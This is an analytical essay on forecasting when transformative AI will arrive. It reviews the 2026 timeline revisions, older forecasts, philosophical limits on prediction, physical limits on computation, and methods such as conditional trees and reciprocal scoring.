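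*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again in April. METR's revised time horizons had grown faster than the old ones, and new models had continued the fast trend. After trying Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, from three years of human work to one. This change in judgement would have moved the date earlier even if the trend had stayed the same.

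By August, the authors thought time horizons were a weak basis for forecasting, because nobody knew what length corresponds to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1))

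Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. But estimates of today's uplift vary widely. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest possible value. With everything else the same, those two figures give September 2027 and spring 2030.

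Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also disagreed about how long automation could take, despite using the same model and much the same evidence. Kokotajlo was 90% sure of an Automated Coder by April 2030, and Lifland only by October 2070.

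### The November revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and gave chances of 35% to 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They were writing on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, and inferred from METR's estimates that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That would put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, this speedup had been the quantity furthest behind the scenario.

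Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. The new forecast used only the simulated futures that matched METR's figures, and their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because it ruled out many of the futures in which progress was accelerating fastest. Simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how well AI chooses experiments, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

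Filtering is a sound way to learn from evidence if the evidence is accurate. But when a good model calls something very unlikely, a report that it has happened may be mistaken. Suppose METR's methods would find a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Starting from 4%, the chance that it is real is

(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 14%

If false alarms happened only 5% of the time, the chance would be 40%. These error rates are invented, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence and good reasons to doubt their model. Still, if the 1.7 is right, the August model was badly wrong, and the dates for 2027 come partly from the same model. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

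Many others were surprised too. thezvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a later post, thezvi argues that forecasters changed their dates because they had been wrong not to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. He agrees with the direction of the change but thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50%.

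*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the strongest objection to the later milestone. METR studied how much AI helps with AI research, so its report provides little evidence about whether an excellent AI researcher would soon become better than experts at everything else. That step may require data from fields where results are slow or hard to judge. METR's findings give people who already expected a delay at that stage no reason to change their minds. The objection applies much less to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs only to be good at AI research.

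### Kurzweil and Legg

Two much older forecasts now look close to correct. In 1999, and again in *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. He based this on trends in the cost of computing, which are better evidence than his curve of historical milestones. At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with a mean estimate of 2028.

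People remember these dates partly because they now look good, while other forecasts were too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and the mathematician I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before 2000. If a hundred forecasters had each picked a year at random between 2000 and 2100, about eleven would have been within five years of 2030, and several of those forecasts could look impressive in hindsight.

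The two forecasts are also weaker evidence than two independent successes would be, because Legg has said he formed his view after reading Kurzweil's 1999 book. Kurzweil's wider record is poor. Dan Luu checked predictions by him and other futurists and found them mostly wrong.

Legg has the better claim to forecasting skill, because he published a probability distribution and kept to it for years. By a rough calculation, it gave about a two-in-three chance of human-level AI by the end of 2030. If the typical expert at the time would have said 25%, the arrival of human-level AI by then would favour Legg's view over theirs by less than three to one. That would be some evidence of skill, but one success can't show that someone is good at predicting when inventions will arrive.

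Both men deserve credit for expecting growth in computing power to drive AI when many researchers did not. They deserve less credit for the exact years. If computation per dollar grows 1.5-fold each year, a thousandfold error in the computation a mind requires moves the predicted date by 17 years. Estimates of the brain's computation vary by at least that much, so a forecaster who used them and came within a few years was also lucky.

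### Sound updating or lack of knowledge?

A good forecaster should change her probabilities when new evidence arrives, and there has been a lot of it in AI since 2020. But a forecaster who knows very little will also change her dates often, because each new result seems important to someone with few firm beliefs. We need some way to tell these two kinds of forecaster apart.

One test of forecasters is whether their revisions go in a predictable direction. If a forecaster expects to give an earlier date next year, she should give it now. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys and the medians on Metaculus mostly moved earlier, which suggests that these groups were slow to learn. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, so it does better on this test, although all three of its revisions in 2026 went the same way. A few revisions in one direction could also come from a single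 unforeseeable event.

The size of the revisions matters too. Suppose someone gives a probability p that an event will happen by a fixed date, and keeps revising it until the answer is known. If she is calibrated, then on average

sum of (each change in probability)² = p × (1 − p)

At 50%, the total is 0.25. Forecasters whose changes regularly add up to more than that are overreacting to weak evidence, and those whose changes add up to less are responding too slowly.

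Kokotajlo's revisions look reasonable on this measure. In August he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030, a range that included both medians he had given earlier in 2026. Lifland's change in November is harder to defend. In August he gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027, so he can hardly have given more than about a 20% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year. By November he thought this more likely than not. A rise from 20% to 50% contributes 0.09, more than half of the 0.16 he should have expected over the whole life of the question, and the rise was based mainly on one heavily redacted report. A single large change can be right, but several in different directions would be a bad sign.

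Someone could run this test properly on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, because the group publishes full probability distributions. Many other forecasters don't state probabilities precisely enough to test. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months AI will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. If neither happens by May 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether he was wrong.

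The revisions so far seem to be partly responses to evidence and partly guesswork. Forecasters who followed the trends in computing, benchmarks and revenue had real knowledge about the next year or two, and changing their dates when those trends sped up was sensible, if sometimes late. But a date for human-level AI also depends on how much ability it requires. Cotra had to guess this requirement, and Kokotajlo cut his own by two-thirds after seeing one model. The date also depends on whether research skill carries over to other work, which METR's report doesn't address.

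Repeated measurements would help settle which reading is right. If further studies at Anthropic and other companies find speed-ups close to the revised model's predictions, the November change will look like sound updating. If the speed-up falls back towards 1.2, or the model needs new inputs each time to explain the result, lack of knowledge will be the better explanation. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would support the authors' view of AI research, but Tadepalli's objection would remain until the same systems had been tested in other fields.

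## What can be said about the far future without knowing the pace?

Some claims about the far future hold whether AI takes five years or two hundred to surpass people. For example, no computer can break the laws of physics, and progress will slow if governments ban large training runs. Two well-known arguments against prediction do not rule out such limits and conditional claims, or claims about broad tendencies. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that nobody can see past the arrival of minds greater than ours. Both were right that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries or particular choices.

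### Popper's argument

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that social scientists can find laws of history and use them to predict the future. Masrani quotes Popper's outline of the argument in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

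The argument depends mostly on Popper's claim that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". His proof, which uses a technique he credited to Alan Turing, concerns a predictor that tries to predict its own results. If a machine works out today exactly what it will first discover tomorrow, it has made the discovery today, so the prediction was wrong. The same reasoning applies to a whole society of scientists.

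Nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance, but some predictions about it are still possible. A mathematician can't write out today the proof of a theorem that someone will first find in 2040, because she would then have found it already. She can still give a 60% chance that somebody will prove the theorem by then.

Popper also accepted conditional predictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientists mostly make predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and modern society is none of these. A projection is a conditional prediction, so Popper's argument does not rule it out. An unconditional forecast of AI in 2060 is more vulnerable to that argument, because the outcome depends on what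 people discover before then.

Masrani applies this to AI by separating laws from trends. Climate scientists use physical laws that will still hold in 2100, while AI forecasters use trends that will stop, such as Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had argued that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree. Climate policy also depends on future technology and politics, which would be unpredictable if Popper's argument is right, yet few people conclude that planning for 2100 is pointless.

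Masrani is right that climate scientists have a better foundation for their projections, since no known law connects computing power to intelligence. But trends can support some predictions, contrary to Popper. Farmer and Lafond's trend lines gave useful forecasts of technology costs up to 20 years ahead, although the improvements depended on knowledge nobody had at the start. The effects of many small discoveries can average out, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing whose house will burn. This averaging doesn't help predict a single large discovery, and Genewein and colleagues think it nearly impossible to predict a real paradigm shift in AI.

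Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, likewise held that Popper's critique overshoots its goal, and discussed how to study the long-range future in a falsifiable way. Claims about limits are good candidates, because a single machine that exceeded a supposed limit would refute the claim.

### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest futures millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. These minds would drive progress and create even greater ones, so people would have to discard their old models of the world.

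Vernor Vinge used "greater intelligence" to mean more than faster thinking. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of experience, would reach any human insight. If a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, we couldn't predict its ideas by imagining ourselves with more time to think.

A chess player facing a champion has a milder version of this problem. She can't predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion, but she can predict that the champion will beat her and that every move will obey the rules. She can foresee her loss only because she knows the champion wants to win. If nobody knows a superintelligence's goals, its ability makes the outcome harder to predict.

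Vinge himself made some predictions about what would follow the singularity. He expected superhuman minds to communicate far faster than people can speak, and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex design work. That made his forecast easier to test than many later ones.

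*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity between what Popper called "prophecy" and "technological prediction". A prophecy is a forecast of something nobody can prevent, such as a typhoon, while a technological prediction is a forecast of how people can get a result, such as a shelter that will survive one. Vinge's Singularity resembles the typhoon in that its consequences are beyond our understanding, but people would have to build it, as they would the shelter.

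### Physical limits

In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always has a minimum cost in energy:

minimum energy per bit erased = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 K, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts, which is 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum. Efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year would close that gap in about 30 years.

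Landauer's limit also suggests how long today's hardware growth could last on Earth. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to the planet, and chips that used all of it at Landauer's limit could perform about 6 × 10^34 operations a second. If the world's AI chips now equal 30 million H100s, that is about two trillion times their current computing power. Genewein and colleagues' figures for better chips and growing investment imply 3.75-fold growth a year, which would reach that maximum in about 21 years. If the starting figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate changes by less than two years.

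Engineers could get around this limit by putting computers in space or by using reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. Electricity shortages would probably slow growth much sooner. Anyone who extends current hardware growth to 2060 needs to explain where the energy would come from.

The same calculation gives no reason to expect AI to stop near human level. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, all of that sunlight could power as much computation as about seven billion brains for every person alive.

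Other physical limits are much further away. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer could do if it used all the energy in its mass. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most

2E ÷ (πħ) operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. With E = mc², one kilogram allows about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, more than 10^35 times as many as an H100 performs. Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a ball of plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and nobody knows how to build or control one.

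In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated a limit on all future computation. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, most galaxies will move permanently out of reach, and any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The universe will also never cool below about 10^−30 K, so erasing a bit will always take some minimum energy. Dividing the total energy by this minimum gives about 10^120 bits. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of 10^120 in 600 years, so Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could last no longer than that. If the doubling time were four months, the limit would be about 133 years.

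Physical limits such as Lloyd's show that no curve, even a hyperbolic one, can rise forever, but they are too loose to help much with forecasts for 2050. A forecaster needs to know whether growth will stop at ten times or a trillion times today's level, and both are far below Lloyd's limit.

Genewein and colleagues list other limits that no amount of intelligence would remove. Some experiments on living things, economies and the weather have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate them well enough. Measurements are never perfectly precise, and some problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve exactly. Signals can't travel faster than light, so they take at least 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth. A modern chip completes about 100 million cycles in that time, so an AI spread over the planet couldn't act as one tightly connected mind at chip speed. Genewein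 and colleagues acknowledge that we can't tell from such limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

### The top of the scale

Intelligence also has a theoretical maximum, at least on one definition. Two of Genewein's co-authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, earlier proposed scoring an agent on every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

score = the sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × expected reward

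Here K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined mathematically, has the highest possible score. It treats every computable world as a hypothesis, updates the probabilities from what it observes, and chooses the actions with the best expected long-run reward. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each additional gain of the same size.

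AIXI makes it possible to define the top of the scale without knowing how AI will develop, but it doesn't show how close a physical machine could come. The score may also measure the wrong thing, because success averaged over all computable worlds may not predict success in ours very well.

### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues consider four ways in which AI could go from roughly human level to superintelligence. The table lists the frictions they discuss for each.

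| Route | How it would work | What could slow or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, more data and larger models | High-quality text may run out later this decade, and money and resources would have to keep growing |
| New paradigms | New designs or training methods | Nobody can say when or whether the ideas will come |
| Collectives | Many AI systems dividing up work, as a company does | Coordination costs, false information spreading between systems, and too little variety among copies |
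| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems speeding up AI research | Evaluation may not keep up, and experiments take time and resources |

An AI can improve itself without rewriting its own code. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games, while its design stayed fixed. AI systems could also improve as a group by specialising. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein couldn't have derived general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, no matter how many books he had.

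A company can pursue several routes at once and put more effort into another if one hits a ceiling. If each of the four routes had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be 1 in 16. The chance is higher than this calculation suggests because the failures wouldn't be independent. All four routes need chips and electricity, and any of them could stall if nobody could tell good AI work from bad.

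The best argument that AI won't stop at human level is that many copies could work together. A company with one human-level AI could run millions of copies, speed them up and let them share what they learned. Genewein and colleagues think the result would almost certainly be superintelligence, even if no single copy became cleverer. This depends on how well more workers can replace better ones. A million identical researchers might make the same mistakes, and they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. But human organisations already do things that no individual can, even though people communicate much more slowly than AI copies could, so some gain from numbers seems very likely.

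### Will everything possible get built?

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture. It states that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If superintelligence is possible, the conjecture implies that someone will build it, barring a catastrophe or a lasting halt to research.

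The conjecture is based on the reasoning that even a small yearly chance adds up. If a technology has a 1% chance of being developed in any year, the chance that nobody will have it is 60% after 50 years but less than 1% after 500. The conjecture can therefore be true and still provide almost no information about the next 50 years.

The yearly chance may fall over time, however, because the remaining problems get harder, people lose interest, or laws and customs against the technology grow stronger. If it starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth of its value every year, there is a 61% chance that nobody will ever develop the technology. Bostrom accepted that the conjecture would be false if some important technology were possible but too hard to develop even with unlimited time.

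Popper would probably have objected that no observation could refute a prediction with no deadline. That is a fair objection to using the conjecture as a forecast. The conjecture works better as a challenge to anyone who says that superintelligence is possible but will never exist, since they need to explain what would stop every future attempt.

### Could values last for millions of years?

AI might also make some features of society permanent. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values, and institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years. Past regimes changed partly because leaders died, successors disagreed and rivals defeated them. An institution run by AI systems could keep exact copies of its founding goals and of the minds that understood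 them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it might have no rivals strong enough to overthrow it.

Preserving the information is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of a bit, each with a 1% chance of being wrong by the end of the year, and repairs them by majority vote at the end of each year. The vote would be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 11 copies, it would be wrong about once in two billion years, and 25 copies of each bit would protect a billion-bit document at least as well.

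The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a war, a sabotaged update or a shared flaw could change every copy at once. Perfect copies also don't settle how to apply the founders' goals to situations they never imagined. Vinge thought that an immortal mind that never grows would eventually look like a repeating tape loop, but that one that grows enough may have little in common with the mind it used to be. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could consult preserved copies of earlier minds, but it would do so only if it still wanted to follow them.

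The argument shows that lock-in is possible, but not how likely it is. Lock-in would require the founders to agree and to know how to give AI systems the goals they intended. If it is possible, then whenever AGI arrives, choices made soon afterward could matter for much longer than past political choices did. People today could foresee this without knowing whose values would last.

### When a forecast hides a choice

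Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation were so great that any country that banned it would let someone else develop it first.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such claims back to the historian Henry Adams, who saw in the growth of coal production a general law of accelerating progress. He predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. Later writers based the argument on computer chips instead of coal. Fisher and Severini distinguish writers such as Vinge and Kurzweil, who treated a transformation as certain, from those such as Bostrom, who treated it as likely. Bostrom's claim depended on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and he took neither for granted.

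Fisher and Severini object mainly to the effect of believing that AGI is inevitable. Companies and governments that believe this each have a reason to build it before their rivals do. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People can then mistake the result of their own decisions for something that was going to happen anyway.

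Popper had felt the same pull as a young man. Masrani quotes an interview in which Popper described communist doctrine as a trap. According to the doctrine, socialism was inevitable, so a decent person had a duty to help bring it about with as little violence as possible, and anyone who resisted shared the blame for the deaths. Masrani thinks some people who worry about the far future have fallen into a similar trap, because a supposedly certain future can make present suffering seem unimportant. This criticism doesn't apply to someone who gives superintelligence a 30% chance and wants to prepare for it.

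The history of nuclear weapons supports part of each side's case. Several countries built them once they were possible, as Vinge's reasoning would suggest. But on Tetlock's list of countries that might openly go nuclear, only 12% of the answers were yes after 25 years. Competition made it likely that some country would build the weapon, but it didn't force every capable country to do so. AI may be harder to restrain because it is profitable and software is easy to copy.

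Fisher and Severini are less convincing when they treat the debate as mainly philosophical. People's views of history do affect how they interpret a curve, but METR's test results and the return to research are measurable. Fisher and Severini's criticism also applies to sceptics who treat levelling off as a law. In 2005, the physicist Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at about 72% of people. In the United States, adoption has since reached about 92%.

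Gilman argues more broadly in *Thinking Historically about the Future* that people who can explain the past are too quick to assume they can extrapolate the future, although history comes from structure, choice and chance acting together. In AI, the cost of chips is part of the structure, and a government's decision to restrict them is a choice. We can't tell from a trend line what people will decide next, even though it reflects their past decisions.

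### Slowing down on purpose

A deliberate slowdown would move some dates much more than others. Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute. It is about 2.9 years away at Genewein and colleagues' unrounded growth rate of 11.25-fold a year. If governments froze spending on chips at today's level, better chips and algorithms would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the wait would be 4.6 years. If they froze total computing power, algorithms alone would give threefold growth a year, and the wait would be 6.3 years. The real delays could be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms.

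A partial limit might delay a nearby milestone by only a few years. Delaying a milestone from 2030 to 2080 would require a slowdown that covers nearly every country, restricts research as well as hardware, and lasts for decades. Vinge doubted that any such ban could hold, though he wrote that people are free to set the initial conditions. Even a short delay could matter if people used it to decide what goals the first superintelligence should have.

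Forecasters can show this dependence by giving a separate probability for each case. Lifland and colleagues did part of this in November, when they gave their 2027 date for a Superhuman AI Researcher assuming no deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. An investor could use that figure, but a government deciding whether to impose the slowdown needs the 50% and the 10%, because the 38% includes a guess about its own decision.

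## Which forecasting methods still give usable guidance over decades?

Nobody can reliably predict when a milestone decades away will occur if the growth rate may be changing. But forecasters can work out which decisions depend on the date and which early events should change people's minds. Researchers have mostly tested methods for doing this on questions that resolved within weeks or a few years, so the case for using them over longer periods rests partly on reasoning about how they work.

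### Weighting several growth laws

A forecaster who can't tell which growth law is right can keep several and give each a probability. Suppose an important threshold is 20 doublings away and the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, then

years to threshold = 0.5 × (1 − r^20) ÷ (1 − r)

If every doubling takes six months, a threshold 20 doublings away is 10 years off. If the first doubling takes six months and each one after it is 5% shorter than the last, the threshold is 6.4 years away. If each is 10% longer, it is 28.6 years away.

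Suppose the forecaster gives the faster, constant and slower laws probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. The central date, meaning the first date by which arrival is at least 50% likely, is then 10 years away. After a few good test results, she changes the probabilities to 50%, 30% and 20%. The central date moves from 10 years away to 6.4, but the chance of arrival within 12 years rises only from 70% to 80%.

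She should also include a law under which the threshold never arrives, such as an S-curve that levels off below it. The last three rows of the table give this law a weight of 20% or 30% and reduce the other weights in proportion.

| Faster / constant / slower / never | Central date | Chance within 12 years | Chance of ever arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% / 0% | 10 years | 70% | 100% |
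| 50% / 30% / 20% / 0% | 6.4 years | 80% | 100% |
| 24% / 32% / 24% / 20% | 10 years | 56% | 80% |
| 40% / 24% / 16% / 20% | 10 years | 64% | 80% |
| 21% / 28% / 21% / 30% | 28.6 years | 49% | 70% |

With a 20% chance of "never", her change of weights no longer moves the central date. Raising that chance to 30% moves the central date from 10 years to 28.6 years but lowers the chance of arrival within 12 years by only seven percentage points. The average wait isn't useful here because it is infinite in every row that includes "never".

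Part of this contrast comes from using exact dates. If each law's date could typically be off by a factor of 1.35 in either direction, the original change of weights would move the central date from about 10.3 years to 8.5, and the chance within 12 years from 59% to 71%. Neither number is clearly steadier than the other. The better reasons to report the chance of reaching the threshold by a fixed date are that decisions have deadlines and that the figure still makes sense if the threshold may never be reached.

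The distance to the threshold is often uncertain too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a 1995 textbook extrapolated the ratings of chess programs and correctly predicted that one would overtake the best human in 1997. The target, the world champion's rating, was known, but nobody has a comparable figure for superintelligence. A mistake about the threshold matters most if progress is slowing. If the threshold were 30 doublings away instead of 20, the wait would grow from 6.4 years to 7.9 under the faster law, but from 28.6 years to 82 under the slower one.

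The standard way to update the weights with new data is to multiply each law's weight by how well it predicted the data, then rescale the weights to total 100%. The three laws predict that the first four doublings will take 22.3, 24 and 27.8 months. If they take 23 months, with a typical measurement error of two months, weights of 30%, 40% and 30% become about 43%, 54% and 2%. Those two years of data would almost rule out the slower law, but they couldn't separate the other two or rule out a slowdown that starts later.

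The starting weights are mostly a matter of judgement, since several curves fitted Epoch AI's data almost equally well. There is better evidence for combining people's forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts probably helps because people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. A mistake shared by all the growth laws, such as relying on a test that no longer measures progress well, would not cancel out.

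### Forecasting conditions and order

A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs a separate forecast for each option. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how decisions would affect the outcome. They recommend asking how the outlook would differ under particular investments, strategies or diplomatic agreements.

These conditional questions are easy to misread. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mandate, because governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are rising. Similarly, someone might think an AI disaster more likely if governments ban large training runs, because a ban would probably follow a frightening accident. To avoid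 this, the question should ask what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed as it is today.

Conditional forecasts can also identify early events that should change a distant probability. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events by interviewing three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that probability a lot and were at least 10% likely to happen. An event could depend on an earlier one, so the result looks like a tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

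Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. For a distant outcome U and an early event E, these estimates have to fit together:

P(U) = P(E) × P(U if E happens) + P(not E) × P(U if E doesn't happen)

Suppose a forecaster gives the distant outcome a 10% chance. An early event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. Learning whether the event happened would therefore move the estimate by an average of 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. A second event would raise the estimate to 60% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so learning whether it happened would move the estimate by only about one point on average. The institute's measure, the value of information, follows the same principle, so an event that would change the estimate a lot still scores badly if it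 is very unlikely.

The institute compared 13 of its questions with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the institute's were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, the institute's were 11 times as informative, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

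The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible value of information, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. A question about revenue from deep learning, which people could check much sooner, scored 1.7%. Knowing the answer to any one of these questions would leave most of the uncertainty about 2100 unresolved.

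The experiment tested only whether the questions seemed informative to forecasters. The eight superforecasters gave quick answers about very unlikely events, and they may not change their minds in the way they predicted. The researchers want to check this when the first questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters and experts also seemed to want different evidence, although the samples were too small to be sure. Superforecasters mostly valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts, who were much more worried, preferred questions about advanced capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in giving AI the intended goals. If this difference is real, an event that persuades one group might not persuade the other.

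Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lists ten of these questions, which anyone can answer. The series stays open until 2100, so it could provide a public record of how forecasts change as the early events happen or don't.

When one event depends on another, their order can be easier to forecast than their dates. For example, AI's ability to do year-long tasks depends on its ability to do month-long ones. If the earlier event hasn't happened, a planner knows that the later one is not imminent, whatever growth law AI progress follows.

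The order of two milestones is much less certain when neither requires the other. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, so they probably put cheap hydrogen and an Olympiad gold medal for AI in the wrong order.

### Scoring forecasts before the answer is known

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a claim about 2060 if nobody will check it while they are alive. One solution is to score them on related questions that resolve sooner. This didn't help identify whom to trust in the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on the first resolved questions had no clear relation to views about 2100. General forecasting skill isn't enough, so a claim about 2060 should come with predictions for the next few years that follow from the same reasoning. For example, someone who expects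 electricity shortages to stall AI should predict when electricity prices or grid connection delays will begin to rise.

The other solution is to score a forecaster against other forecasters. In reciprocal scoring, organisers split skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and unbiased, her best guess at their answer is also her best guess at the truth. The organisers can pay her immediately, even for a question about the next century.

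Karger and colleagues use an example of three forecasters, who win only if they all give the same answer, to explain how this could go wrong. Asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. The reward is the same in all three cases, and nobody gains by being the only one to change her answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three always works hard, the others can match her only by working hard too.

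Forecasters might also hold back information they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends in opposite groups could agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would need to keep membership anonymous.

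To test the method, the researchers asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions in early June 2021 about things such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases on 30 June. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups, which offered a prize for accuracy, a prize for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or a prize drawn by lottery. The table shows each group's median standardised error.

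| Group | Error in central forecast | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prize by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prize for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters' predictions made central forecasts about as accurate as those of people who tried to match the truth. Across the full range of forecasts, people offered a prize for accuracy did slightly better.

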